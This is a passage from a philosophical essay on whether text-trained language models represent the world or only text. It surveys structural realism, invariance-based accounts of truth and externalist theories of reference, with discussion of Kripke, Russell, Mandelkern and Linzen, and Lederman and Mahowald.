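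One of Ruyant's reasons for this view is that many tokens are only fragments of words. Some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and a fragment of a word does not stand for a fragment of a thing. But a word can name a thing even if its parts do not stand for parts of that thing, as "Lisbon" names a city although its letters do not stand for districts.

Ruyant also argues that since people naturally take an algorithm trained on molecular data to represent molecules, they should take one trained on text to represent something linguistic. But this comparison may support the opposing view, that the model also represents what the text describes, because molecular data are files of instrument readings and chemists do not conclude that the algorithm represents files.

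The name also favors this view, since the makers call these systems models of language, not of the world. However, the makers also sell them as sources of answers about medicine, law and history. Ruyant regards asking a chatbot about the world directly as a misuse that vendors encourage. That position is hard to maintain on a theory in which makers and established practice help to set the norms, because if enough people keep using the map of Lisbon in Brussels, and the publisher approves, the norm has changed.

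Ruyant does not think that language models represent English as such, either. They contain facts that nobody needs to know to speak English, such as Pluto's removal from the list of planets in 2006. Developers also filter the training text, partly by its likeness to trusted sources such as Wikipedia, and train the model further on people's ratings. Ruyant concludes that a model represents a class of "appropriate" text that its makers have constructed. On this view, a conversation with a chatbot is a kind of fiction in which the user imagines how such an exchange would go. An invented fact is not a defect in the model, because the model was never meant to be accurate about the world. Ruyant accepts that people can draw conclusions about the world from a model, but indirectly, through conclusions about language.

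Coelho Mollo and Millière reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the same sort of training. They argue that it can favour internal states that track the world when criteria from outside language affect what the model is optimised for. A rater applies such a criterion when marking down an answer that gives Sydney, rather than Canberra, as the capital of Australia. This reply is strong for models trained this way, but weaker for a model trained only to predict the next token.

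Ruyant may also be right about the model as a tool without being right about its internal states. Someone translating a beekeeping manual into German has to produce appropriate German, and a reviewer may judge the result purely as German, but the translator still thinks about bees while translating.

### What compression loses

Matthew Kelly's *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing* describes a different loss between text and model, the loss of links to evidence. Kelly treats training as compression, which keeps what recurs across many texts. The form of a citation recurs, and so do the places where citations usually appear. The link between a particular citation and what its source found belongs to one occasion, and compression does not preserve it in a way that anyone could trace. A model can therefore write "Smith (2019)" in the right place without the words referring to anything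 Smith wrote, whereas a scholar who cites the paper has ideally read it.

Kelly expects larger models to produce more accurate and convincing citations without restoring the tie to their sources. Letting a model look up documents helps, but Kelly counts that as a separate mechanism added to the compression. The claim seems too strong for famous works, since thousands of texts repeat what Darwin argued in *On the Origin of Species* and a model can learn it as a regularity. Kelly can reply that the model would still be reproducing what people commonly say about Darwin, without having followed the evidence itself.

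In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly says that this is compatible with internal states being about things in the world, so it does not establish the text-only view. People often lose the same ties. Few people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia can say where they learned it, but their belief is still about Canberra. The paper also holds that models compress both the patterns of the text and the conceptual distinctions and relations that language expresses. On this account, their outputs lack the evidential backing that would normally justify trusting them.

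### The historian's documents

Historians know the battle of Cannae, which Hannibal won in 216 BC, only through written accounts. Polybius put the Roman dead at about 70,000 and Livy at under 50,000. A historian who wonders which figure is nearer the truth is asking about the battle rather than the texts, because each text is clear about its own figure.

Defenders of the text-only view will answer that the historian has also seen horses, rivers and frightened people, whereas the model has only text. This objection differs from the objection that the model's only access to the battle is through text.

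A model may also predict text better if it represents the battle of Cannae separately from the accounts of it. For Polybius, Livy and a modern textbook, it could use one set of states for what the accounts share and others for each writer's habits. A critic can describe the shared part as what people generally say about Cannae. Where all the accounts agree, nothing in the text distinguishes that description from the battle itself.

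A representation can also refer to something through an intermediary without resembling it. Goodman described a chain of reference in which a picture of a bald eagle refers to the United States, though it looks nothing like the country. The picture denotes a bird, the bird exemplifies the label "bold and free", and the label applies to the country. Suárez's graph of the bridge lacks the eagle's established use and does not refer to Edinburgh through a similar chain, but Suárez allows that people could adopt it as an emblem of the city.

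Words usually keep their established uses when they are copied. A medieval scribe who knew no Greek could copy the *Iliad* letter by letter, and the copy would be about Troy even if the scribe thought only about the shapes of the letters. A language model's sentences could likewise be about Lisbon while its internal states were only about words. The comparison is less apt for a model that can work out the distance between two cities that no text mentions together, since a scribe who only copied letters could not add a correct line to the poem.

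## The view that text gives knowledge of relations but not of the things related

A reader can learn from an atlas how far west of Madrid Lisbon lies without learning what either city is like. A model trained on text may know the whole world in this way. On this view, its internal states represent relations among the cities themselves, not just among sentences about them, but leave the nature of the cities unknown. Epistemic structural realists in the philosophy of science hold a similar view about people, that we can know the structure of the world but not the nature of the things that have it.

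### What outlived the ether

Henri Poincaré came to this position partly by thinking about discarded theories, which he thought had captured the "true relations" between objects that nature hides from us. John Worrall revived the idea in 1989 to reconcile two arguments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) describes. One is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. The other is that many successful theories turned out to be badly wrong about what exists, so present theories may well be wrong too.

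Worrall's main case comes from optics. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a surface such as glass reflects, on the assumption that light is a vibration in the ether, an elastic solid that fills all space. Let *i* be the angle at which the light arrives and *r* the angle at which it continues into the glass, both measured from the perpendicular. Ignoring signs, the amplitude of the reflected light as a fraction of the incoming amplitude is

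sin(*i* − *r*) / sin(*i* + *r*) for light vibrating across the plane of the rays, and

tan(*i* − *r*) / tan(*i* + *r*) for light vibrating within that plane.

For ordinary glass and an angle of 30°, *r* is about 19.5° and the fractions are 0.24 and 0.16. Intensity is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the glass reflects about 5.8 per cent of the light vibrating across the plane and 2.5 per cent of the light vibrating within it. Fresnel thought that amplitude was the distance the ether moved. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory has no elastic solid, and amplitude in it is the strength of an electromagnetic field. The equations stayed the same, and Worrall concluded that the continuity was "one of form or structure, not of content".

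A less mathematical example comes from chemistry before Antoine Lavoisier, when chemists believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also treated combustion, breathing and the calcination of metals as one kind of process, with the smelting of ore as its reverse, and Lavoisier's oxygen theory kept these relations. A model trained only on chemistry books from 1770 could learn these relations correctly, although its state for "phlogiston" would correspond to nothing in the world. The view is attractive because it explains how a learner could get a good deal right from describers who were mistaken about what exists.

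Structural realists disagree about how much we can know. On the mildest version of their view, we cannot know individual things but can know their properties and relations. A stricter version also rules out knowledge of the properties that things have in themselves. On the strictest version, we can know only the logical pattern of the relations. A model could then learn that some relation arranges Lisbon, Madrid, Rome and Athens in a line, but not that the relation is "further west than". This version is also the most exposed to Newman's objection that shared structure is trivial.

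### From percepts to causes

Psillos (2001), in *Is Structural Realism Possible?*, calls Worrall's route the downward path, because it begins with full scientific realism and weakens it. Bertrand Russell had taken the upward path, which begins with experience. In *The Analysis of Matter* (Russell, 1927), people are directly aware only of percepts, such as patches of colour and noises, which lie at the end of causal chains from the outside world. They have to infer everything else. Votsis (2005), in *The Upward Path to Structural Realism*, identifies two principles behind the inference:

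1. Different effects have different causes.
2. Relations among effects mirror relations among their causes, in the sense of having the same logical and mathematical properties.

Psillos named only the first of these, calling it the Helmholtz–Weyl principle, and Votsis complains that Psillos overlooked the second. Hearing a scale illustrates both. The notes sound different, so the stimuli must differ, and because the notes form a series in pitch, the stimuli must also form a series in some respect. We can't infer from this what the stimuli are like in themselves. Similarly, Russell thought that physics may use the difference between blue and red but not "the blueness of blue".

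The converse of the first principle is false, because different causes can have the same effect. A man half a mile away, for example, looks the same whether or not he frowns. If *f*(*c*) is the percept that a cause *c* produces, the first principle requires only that *f* be a function, meaning that the same cause never produces two different percepts. The function need not be one-to-one, so the structure of the percepts matches at most part of the structure of the world. Votsis argues that this is all Russell needed.

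Votsis finds Russell unclear on why we should accept the second principle, though one of Russell's examples gives it some support. Someone listens to a conversation while a dictaphone records it, and later plays the recording. The sounds match what the listener remembers, so their structure must have survived in the air and in the grooves of the record, even though neither resembles the sounds we hear.

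A similar argument applies to a language model. Suppose residents of a town write about its streets, a model learns from their writing, and a visitor follows the model's directions to the station and arrives. If this happens regularly, the text and the model must have preserved the structure of the streets. But this shows only that they preserved the structure, which is consistent with the text-only view.

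### Sentences in the place of percepts

Applying Russell's principles to a text-trained model means replacing percepts with sentences and causes with facts. Russell thought that sentences and facts share some structure. "Brutus killed Caesar" and "Caesar killed Brutus" contain the same words, and only their order, which is a relation among the words, shows who killed whom.

Paraphrases are counterexamples to the first principle. "Lisbon is west of Madrid" and "Madrid is east of Lisbon" are different sentences that state the same fact, so a difference in text need not indicate a difference in the world. One can save the principle by counting the writer's language, habits and purposes among the causes of the text. But then much of what we can learn from the sentences is about their writers, as a defender of the text-only view would expect.

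Russell had a similar problem with pennies, which look round from above and oval from the side. The laws of perspective allowed him to group the different appearances together. Some paraphrases follow similar rules. For example, "west of" becomes "east of" when two cities swap places in a sentence. No such rule connects "the Portuguese capital" with "the city that an earthquake destroyed in 1755", and a model has to learn from other sentences that both phrases refer to Lisbon. So the model has to learn which differences in its data matter, whereas Russell began by assuming that every difference in his did.

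Ambiguity is a smaller problem, because Russell had already accepted that different causes can have the same effect. "Athens has mild winters" may be about the Greek capital or the city in Georgia. Russell would have called the sentence vague, like the distant view of the man, because it supports fewer inferences but makes none of them false. An observer can walk closer to see the frown, and a model can use the surrounding text, which will probably mention either the Acropolis or the University of Georgia. If the model still treats the two cities as one, it will draw false conclusions as well as miss true ones. No amount of processing will reveal where or when an unsigned diary page that reads "Rain again today" was written.

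Fiction is a problem for the second principle. Thousands of texts agree that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street, but they agree because Arthur Conan Doyle wrote that he did, not because there was such a detective. Russell could set dreams and hallucinations aside because they don't belong to a group of connected events, as different people's views of a penny do. Sentences about Holmes are well connected, and critics and film-makers confirm the address. So order among sentences is not enough to show a similar order in the world. Libraries and reviewers usually mark novels as novels, which helps, but in the stories Holmes also travels from real London stations to real towns, so a model that ignored the stories would lose some true geography.

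Lies are harder to detect. Russell observed that a false sentence seems to have the structure of the fact that would exist if it were true, and a competent liar also makes it fit what the audience already believes. For about fifty years Soviet mapmakers moved roads and rivers on public maps, as the country's chief cartographer admitted in 1988. Comparing these maps would have exposed little, since the same government controlled them all. Smoke and distorting glass also mislead people, but they obey fixed laws that an observer can work out, whereas liars can change their methods. Where liars control most of the sources, a model loses Russell's method of correcting errors by comparing observations from different points of view.

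Votsis accepts that the principles sometimes fail for perception too, but argues that inferences about structure can still be reliable overall. The same reply is plausible for text about the distances between European capitals, which many independent writers report, but much less plausible for text about the private conversations of medieval queens.

Structural realists can also apply their view to language itself instead of the world it describes. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, argue that a language model can capture the modal structure of language. This structure covers the laws, causes and statistical regularities of language, so it concerns what could happen as well as what does. A model can capture it without reproducing the mechanisms by which people speak, just as Earth-centred astronomy predicted the positions of the planets even though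 it put the wrong body at the centre. Extending the argument from language to cities or planets would take something like Russell's principles.

### Invariance and likelihood

Russell compared different points of view to correct errors of perception. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, proposes something similar for language models. Training by likelihood makes a model give high probability to what people wrote, but likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Unlikely things happen every day, and if "The capital of France is Berlin" appeared often enough in the training text, Berlin would become the probable answer. Drawing on Robert Nozick and the structural realists, Lopez-Paz argues that a better mark of truth is invariance, meaning that an answer stays the same when the source, viewpoint or method changes. People have good reason to believe that Paris is the capital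 because newspapers, teachers and encyclopaedias all agree.

In the proposed test, a model first lists the perspectives that might change the answer to a question. For a set of symptoms, these might be the perspectives of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. The model then answers from each perspective and extracts what the answers have in common. If they share nothing, the model should decline to answer.

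This is a sketch, without experiments. Lopez-Paz acknowledges only limited evidence that an earlier training method based on invariance improved on ordinary training. A single model's perspectives are also not independent sources, so comparing them can reveal the effects of how a question was framed but not an error shared by the whole training text. A model trained only on Soviet public maps would make the same error about a river from every perspective. Sherlock Holmes's address would also stay the same from most perspectives, though perhaps not from a census-taker's, since he never lived there.

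One of Lopez-Paz's examples points to another difficulty for learning from text. Suppose a cause *X* produces an event *Y*, which leaves a trace *Z*:

*Y* = *X* + noise, and *Z* = *Y* + noise.

Let *X* and the noise in *Y* each have variance *v*, which differs between settings, while the noise in *Z* always has variance 1. The best linear prediction of *Y* from *X* multiplies *X* by 1 in every setting. The best linear prediction of *Y* from *Z* multiplies *Z* by *v* / (*v* + ½), which is 0.67 when *v* is 1 and 0.89 when *v* is 4. Only the prediction from the cause, *X*, is invariant. A newspaper report is more like a trace than a cause. How much weight to give it depends on how much the events themselves vary as well as on how careful the reporter is. A model that has only reports must somehow learn this too.

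### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, also emphasise relations, but between a model's internal states. They argue that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning because meaning arises from conceptual role, which is how an internal state relates to the others. Researchers therefore have to examine these relations to find out what a model's states mean, and cannot determine this from its architecture, training data or objective.

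The word "phlogiston" shows how a conceptual-role account of meaning differs from structural realism. Chemists in 1770 gave the word a detailed conceptual role. They thought that charcoal was rich in phlogiston and that a closed volume of air could absorb only a limited amount of it. On a conceptual-role account, that may be enough to give the word a meaning, whether or not phlogiston exists. A structural realist also asks whether the relations hold in the world, and finds that only some of them do.

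Fiction and lies are therefore much less of a problem for Piantadosi and Hill than for someone who models reading on perception. "Sherlock Holmes" can have as rich a conceptual role as "Benjamin Disraeli". But a conceptual role alone does not determine when a state is accurate, so it does not give the state content in the sense that concerns us here. Someone could accept the account as a theory of understanding a word and still need another theory of what the word is about.

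### Whether people know more than relations

If structural realism is right, people don't know the nature of the physical world either, so it seems unfair to hold the same ignorance against a model. The philosopher Moritz Schlick imagined a surgeon swapping someone's optic and auditory nerves, so that the person heard light and saw sound. Lopez-Paz retells the case to show that such a person could still discover the same laws of nature, because the relations among experiences would be unchanged. A defender of language models could treat text as another medium in which those relations appear.

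But Russell thought that people know what their own percepts are like as well as how things are related, and he gave this knowledge of percepts the highest grade of certainty. He wrote that a blind man can know all of physics and still not know something that sighted people know. People who know colour only from descriptions show how much relations alone can teach, but a text-trained model lacks for every sense what these people lack for colour.

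Percepts also let people connect the structure to particular things. Someone looking out of a train window can identify Madrid as the place causing what they now see. A model's nearest equivalent is its tokens, which are further removed from the city because somebody else first had to see it and decide what to mention. People depend on testimony too. Newman noted that it reaches them as "a certain mass of sensations", which they interpret by analogy with the movements of their own bodies. Someone who hears that the sea was freezing can compare the report with cold they have felt, but a text-trained model has no such sensation to draw on.

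In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), David Chalmers argues that there could in principle be a thinker with no senses at all, although there would be significant limits on what it could think about. This answers the argument that language models can't think because they lack senses, but it doesn't show that they do think.

Chalmers has also used structuralism against scepticism. He argues that if we have always lived in a perfect computer simulation, we still have hands, and they are made of bits. Our beliefs about hands are mostly about how they behave and what they affect, and those beliefs would still be true. This suggests that we can have true beliefs about things without knowing their underlying nature. The argument is weaker for a text-trained model, because people in the simulation see and use their hands, whereas the model has only other people's reports of theirs.

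### Numbers

Mathematical objects may have no nature beyond their relations to one another. Ernst Zermelo defined the number 3 as a set with one member, and John von Neumann defined it as a set with three. Arithmetic is the same under both definitions, and in 1965 Paul Benacerraf argued from this that neither set can be the number 3. Mathematical structuralists conclude that being 3 is just having a certain place in the series of numbers, after 2 and before 4. Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that any two systems satisfying his axioms for the natural numbers are isomorphic, so the axioms determine this structure exactly.

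If the structuralists are right, a model that has learned the relations among numbers from text has missed nothing about what numbers are. The model also does not depend on reports from someone who has observed numbers directly, because a written proof gives a reader everything needed to check it. The training text may contain false arithmetic, but the model could in principle find the mistakes by calculating.

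Ontic structural realists, including Ladyman, extend a similar idea to physics and hold that structure is all there is. This is hard to believe about cities, though it may be true of electrons. Another planet could have a city with the same street plan and history as Lisbon, at the same distances from its own Madrid and Rome. It would still be a different city, and a Portuguese guidebook to our Lisbon would not be about it.

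## The view that reference is inherited through chains of human users

The Portuguese guidebook is about our Lisbon and not its double because its writers went to our Lisbon, or learned the name from people who had. Some philosophers think a language model's word "Lisbon" likewise refers to Lisbon because the model took the word from people whose use of it leads back to the city. This claim covers only the words a model produces, and leaves open whether its internal states inherit anything.

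The argument comes from externalism, the view that facts outside a speaker's mind help to determine what the speaker's words refer to.

### How a name is passed on

Saul Kripke developed externalism about names in opposition to an older view, on which speakers associate a description with a name and the name refers to whoever fits it. Many people know only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures from 1970, Kripke imagined that a man named Schmidt had actually found the proof, and that Gödel had got hold of the manuscript and taken the credit. If the description fixed the reference, these people would have been talking about Schmidt when they said "Gödel". But it seems clear that they would have been talking about Gödel and believing something false about him.

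In Kripke's own account, somebody first fixes the reference of a name by pointing to a thing or describing it, which Kripke called a baptism. Other people then pick up the name from those who already use it. Someone who has overheard the name "Feynman" in a marketplace can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman without being able to tell him from Murray Gell-Mann. Kripke added the condition that people who learn a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain.

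Hilary Putnam made a similar case for general words in 1975. He could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" applied only to elms, because he relied on other people who could tell the two apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour. A town needs only a few people who can test gold for everyone else to be able to talk about gold and buy gold wedding rings.

Reference also depends on the speakers' surroundings. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes and rivers contain a different compound, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew the chemistry, so speakers on both had the same beliefs about what they called "water". The word still referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had been using it for.

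Tyler Burge described a patient who has had arthritis for years and tells a doctor that it has spread to the thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge argued in 1979 that the patient had a false belief about arthritis, because the patient had been using the word with whatever meaning it has in the community, a practice called deference. If doctors in the community had used "arthritis" more loosely, the same patient could have said the same thing and been right.

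Gareth Evans thought that Kripke's chains could not fully explain reference. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misapplied it to the island while meaning to use it as others did, so by Kripke's condition it should still name that part of the mainland. Evans proposed in 1973 that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that speakers associate with it, whether or not the information is true. The island became that source for "Madagascar", so on his account the name now refers to the island.

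In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans divided the users of a name into producers and consumers. Producers deal with the thing named and can add to what people know about it, while consumers only take over the name and what others say. For example, everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle".

### What a model needs to join the chain

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies these ideas to text-trained models. In one example, a student named Luke has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly says that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When Luke repeats this in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, they would not be saying anything about anyone.

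On this account, Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" leads back to Peano. Critics argue that a model receives only strings of symbols and that strings do not determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings have histories, and that these histories can determine reference even if the model has no access to them. They take fluent conversation as some evidence that models belong to our speech community, but do not claim to have shown that they do. Membership might also require an implicit intention to use words as others do, which small children presumably have, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have one.

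They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and whose only contact with the world is a screen of text. If Izzy learned to converse through the screen, most people would probably accept that Izzy's word "Peano" referred to Peano. The case is good evidence that isolation from the world does not rule out reference. But Izzy has a human brain, and so presumably has the implicit intentions that a model may lack.

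In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch tries to explain reference in models without these intentions, assuming for the sake of argument that models have no mental states at all. Koch separates learning a name from using it later. People mostly use familiar names automatically, so later uses require only that the speaker not intend to depart from earlier usage, and a system with no intentions trivially meets that requirement. When a name is learned, something must ensure continuity with earlier users. An intention does this in people, and according to Koch a model's design does it too, because training makes the model use words as the writers of its training text used them. Kripke's condition was meant to exclude cases like the aardvark, which Koch thinks cannot arise for a system built this way.

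That claim is too strong for chatbots, which will call an aardvark Napoleon throughout a conversation if the aardvark's owner does. But the model is then following the owner's use of the name instead of the historians', so it is still continuing a chain of human use.

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose a weaker requirement for reference. They recommend removing whatever is peculiar to human beings from existing externalist theories. Applied to Evans's theory, this gives the principle that a system can denote the dominant causal source of the information it received in training. The principle requires neither intentions nor a speech community. Koch suggests that for a language model the "information" could be stored statistics about the words that surround a name. The name would then refer to the main source of the human writers' beliefs about its bearer.

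The two accounts can pick out different people. Suppose that a model's training text contained nothing about Peano except the sentence that Luke read. The chain of uses leads back to Peano, but the proof it reports was Gödel's, so Gödel is arguably the main source of the information. Real training text contains so much about most well-known people that the two accounts will usually pick out the same person.

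### Judging the output as language

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that to decide whether the text a model produces has meaning, we should ask whether the model meets the conditions for using language. Many philosophers have instead asked whether a model's internal states meet the conditions for thoughts to have content, which often include having the right function. Grindrod's reason is that a theory of thought has to explain how anything comes to be about the world in the first place, whereas people who use a word join a system that already has meaning.

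Grindrod first adapts Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of names. A model trained only on text can be a consumer but not a producer, because it has no dealings with the names' bearers. This preserves part of the octopus story, since the octopus could learn to use "coconut" but could never examine one and report something new. A model with cameras and instruments might become a producer of some names. Evans also required a speaker to show an intention to take part in a particular naming practice, but Grindrod drops that requirement.

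Grindrod cites tests of whether models can sort names by type as evidence that they store the information a consumer needs. Given "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", a model has to label Barbara as a person, the UK as a place and the NHS as an organisation. Early models such as GPT-2 did this fairly well without special training. But knowing that Barbara is a person is much less than knowing what people say about a particular Barbara. The detailed answers that models give about famous people are better evidence.

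Grindrod also uses Ruth Millikan's theory, in which meaning depends even less on the speaker's mental states. Millikan holds that people keep reproducing a word or a grammatical form because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers. For example, if statements never gave hearers true beliefs, hearers would stop listening and speakers would have little reason to make them. A particular use of a word gets its meaning from this history of reproduction, not from an accompanying mental state. Grindrod argues that a model's output, unlike the ants' trail, is part of this history because the usefulness of a word explains where writers put it, and the model has learned to put it in the same places.

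Grindrod thinks a simpler program that chose each word based only on the previous one would not qualify, because it would capture too little of why writers chose their words. It is hard to say how much would be enough. Grindrod also acknowledges that a word's usefulness affects a model's output in an unusual way, through statistical analysis of a huge body of past use.

### Whether reference needs intentions

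Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that no such history is enough to give a model's words meaning. They think that speakers' intentions determine what words mean on a given occasion and that models have no suitable intentions. In one example, Sita sees something caught in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally assumes she is talking about one. Most people would still judge that what Sita said was false, so her intention, rather than the most natural interpretation, seems to determine what "bat" meant.

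They extend the point to words that are not obviously ambiguous. Any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to determine which conventions apply. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English. The speaker's intentions can be implicit. It is enough that Sita's concept of the animal explains why she said "bat".

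Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think models lack even implicit intentions. Training rewards only token prediction, and the same kind of network can learn from proteins or brain scans as well as from text. They also say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant. This is true only of the initial vector, because attention can then give the two kinds of bat different vectors, as it does for river banks and savings banks. A defender could call the later state an implicit intention. To count as one, though, the state would have to be about the animal and not just about a pattern of word use, and critics would deny that it is.

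Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that Kripke, a founder of externalism, required a speaker who picks up a name to intend to use it as others do. If picking up the name were enough, someone who called a pet aardvark "Napoleon" would still be referring to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that deference can settle what a word means. If Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window, she can report it without knowing which kind of bat it is, and her word will mean whatever the first speaker meant. But they think she must intend to defer.

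Koch answers that the intention matters only because it keeps later use in line with earlier use, so something else could serve the same purpose. Hattiangadi and Schoubye partly accept this for machines. They agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning although the photocopier intends nothing, because the machine preserves what Carson wrote. They deny that a language model, which produces new sentences, preserves meaning in a comparable way, so the dispute is partly about what training preserves.

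They also object to Cappelen and Dever's principle. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If the boxer Muhammad Ali is the main source of a model's information about the name, the principle implies that the model refers to him even when it tells a customer named Muhammad his credit score. This objection works against a principle that assigns each name a single referent, but a defender could apply the principle to the information active in a particular conversation, which would come mostly from the customer's file.

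If models' words mean nothing, we need to explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers give the output an "ersatz meaning" by, in effect, pretending a competent speaker wrote it. For example, someone who asks which mammals can fly will take "bat" in the answer to mean the animal, because that makes the answer relevant and informative.

### What training preserves

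*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, an essay in the journal nonsite, makes a different objection to Koch. People who pick up a name from a conversation understand the sentences in it, but training uses sentences only as data about which words follow which. The essay compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy, a count that doesn't depend on what Kant meant. Part of the essay's evidence is ChatGPT's description of its own workings, which is weak support because in the appendix ChatGPT says that it was repeating published accounts and could not observe its own processing.

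The essay still concludes that models' sentences can be true or false. It proposes that the intentions of a model's designers give its sentences meaning, just as a thermostat's makers ensure that "70.3 F" on its display reports the temperature. It also suggests that a model treats names as detailed descriptions. That brings back the Gödel problem, because if a model's information about Peano actually fitted Gödel, its uses of "Peano" would refer to Gödel.

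In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald raise a difficulty for the appeal to designers. Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another builds an identical model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second model's text had meaning.

On their own account, a copied word keeps its reference. If a page blows into a faulty photocopier that copies it by accident, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. The original word has basic meaning, which only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce. The copied word has derivative meaning, which it gets from the original. A program that picked words at random from its training text would also be copying them, so its word "Shakespeare" would refer. But if it happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would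 mean nothing, because the words would have come together only by chance.

New sentences therefore need something to connect their words to what they refer to. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that takes a sentence and replaces each name in it with another. From the sentence about Shakespeare it might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably keeps the grammatical structure. They suggest that language models preserve a broader property, intelligibility. A text is intelligible if someone could understand it by the conventions of its language. A model trained on intelligible text nearly always produces intelligible text, but it would produce gibberish if it were trained on gibberish.

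This is a reasonable answer to the comparison with counting "and". Shuffling all the words in the books would not change the count, but a model trained on the shuffled books would produce nonsense.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a model responds only to statistical signs of intelligibility. If English words had the same patterns of use but different meanings, training would produce the same model. However, a photocopier would also make the same marks if the words on the page had different meanings, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning. On an externalist view, the copies would differ in meaning because the originals did.

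### Words other than names

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy accept Mandelkern and Linzen's argument for a narrow class of words, but they doubt the externalist theory behind it. They see why people want a model's names to refer. If "Peano" in a biography written by a model referred to nobody, "Peano taught in Bologna" would be false only under some reader's interpretation. But Mandelkern and Linzen's examples are almost all names and words for natural kinds, such as "water". It is unclear what thing in the world the history of "democracy" or "love" would lead back to. History also doesn't settle what a model refers to with "here" or "us", because those words depend on where speakers are and whom they have in mind.

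Koch's argument covers more than the examples that Baggio and Murphy criticise. It applies to any word that people could introduce by pointing to samples and saying that the word refers to things of the same kind. Koch includes social kinds, such as money, and positions in sport, such as the point guard in basketball. "Democracy" belongs on this list only if democracies have enough in common apart from the name. The problem with "here" remains but is limited, since a model can usually use a place name, such as "Lisbon", instead.

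Baggio and Murphy, like Ruyant, object that tokens may be only fragments of words. They argue that a fragment such as "lessness" may have no history of use. But Lederman and Mahowald's account suggests that a program working letter by letter could still produce meaningful words if it were reliably sensitive to how letters form words in its training text.

Another of their examples may help the externalist. They think a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell English sentences would obviously tell us nothing about reference, however fluent it became. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, because those sentences would have no history of use by people.

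In place of reference, Baggio and Murphy propose that a model's text can be about whatever it would be about if a person had written it. A summary of physics papers would then be about electrons even though the model could not refer to them. This gives readers most of what they need to check whether the summary is true.

### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald think inheritance fails when a model invents a name. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, served on the Committee of Public Safety, grew paranoid and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no writer in the training text had used it for him. In a second example, a model draws a picture out of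 keyboard characters and names its parts. If it called a cat's left ear "Bosk", no earlier writer could have referred to that ear, because it did not exist until the model drew it.

Other people's intentions might supply the reference, but Lederman and Mahowald find problems with each candidate. The intentions of people who rate a model's outputs during training seem unnecessary, because models without that training could probably do the task too. The user's intentions cannot be essential, because a random process could generate the same request. They think readers are the most promising source and consider Cappelen and Dever's proposal that the right interpretation is the one that gives readers the most knowledge. But suppose a species of frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and made it only on nights before rain. People could learn about the weather from the croak, but it would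 not be a word.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the examples are some evidence that models have intentions of their own. They find interpretationism attractive, a theory on which a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. The theory does not require the system to be conscious. They also have some sympathy for the opposite response, on which most of a model's words have inherited meaning but its invented names refer to nothing.

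Inheritance may explain more of these examples than they allow. Kripke accepted that a description can fix the reference of a new name, and Koch thinks models could introduce names this way. A model could describe the ear as the triangle at the top left of the picture, and every word in that description has a history of human use. The description of Marion Starlight is less exact, since Saint-Just and Couthon also served on the committee and died with Robespierre. Even an exact description fixes a name's reference only if someone adopts the name for whatever fits the description, which on Kripke's account requires an intention. Koch's substitute for intention is training, which keeps a model's use of a name in line with earlier use, so it can't help with a new name that has no earlier use.

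## The view that a correspondence represents only what it is used for

The last of the five main views is about a model's internal states rather than its words. On this view, a structural correspondence gives those states content only if the model uses the correspondence to succeed at some task.

The standard example is a rat finding its way to food. The rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, contains place cells, each most active when the rat is in one particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate each other, so relations among the cells correspond to distances on the ground. In several models of route planning, the rat activates sequences of place cells before it moves, then takes the route whose sequence reached the food soonest. If the cells matched the layout badly, the rat would take longer routes or miss the food.

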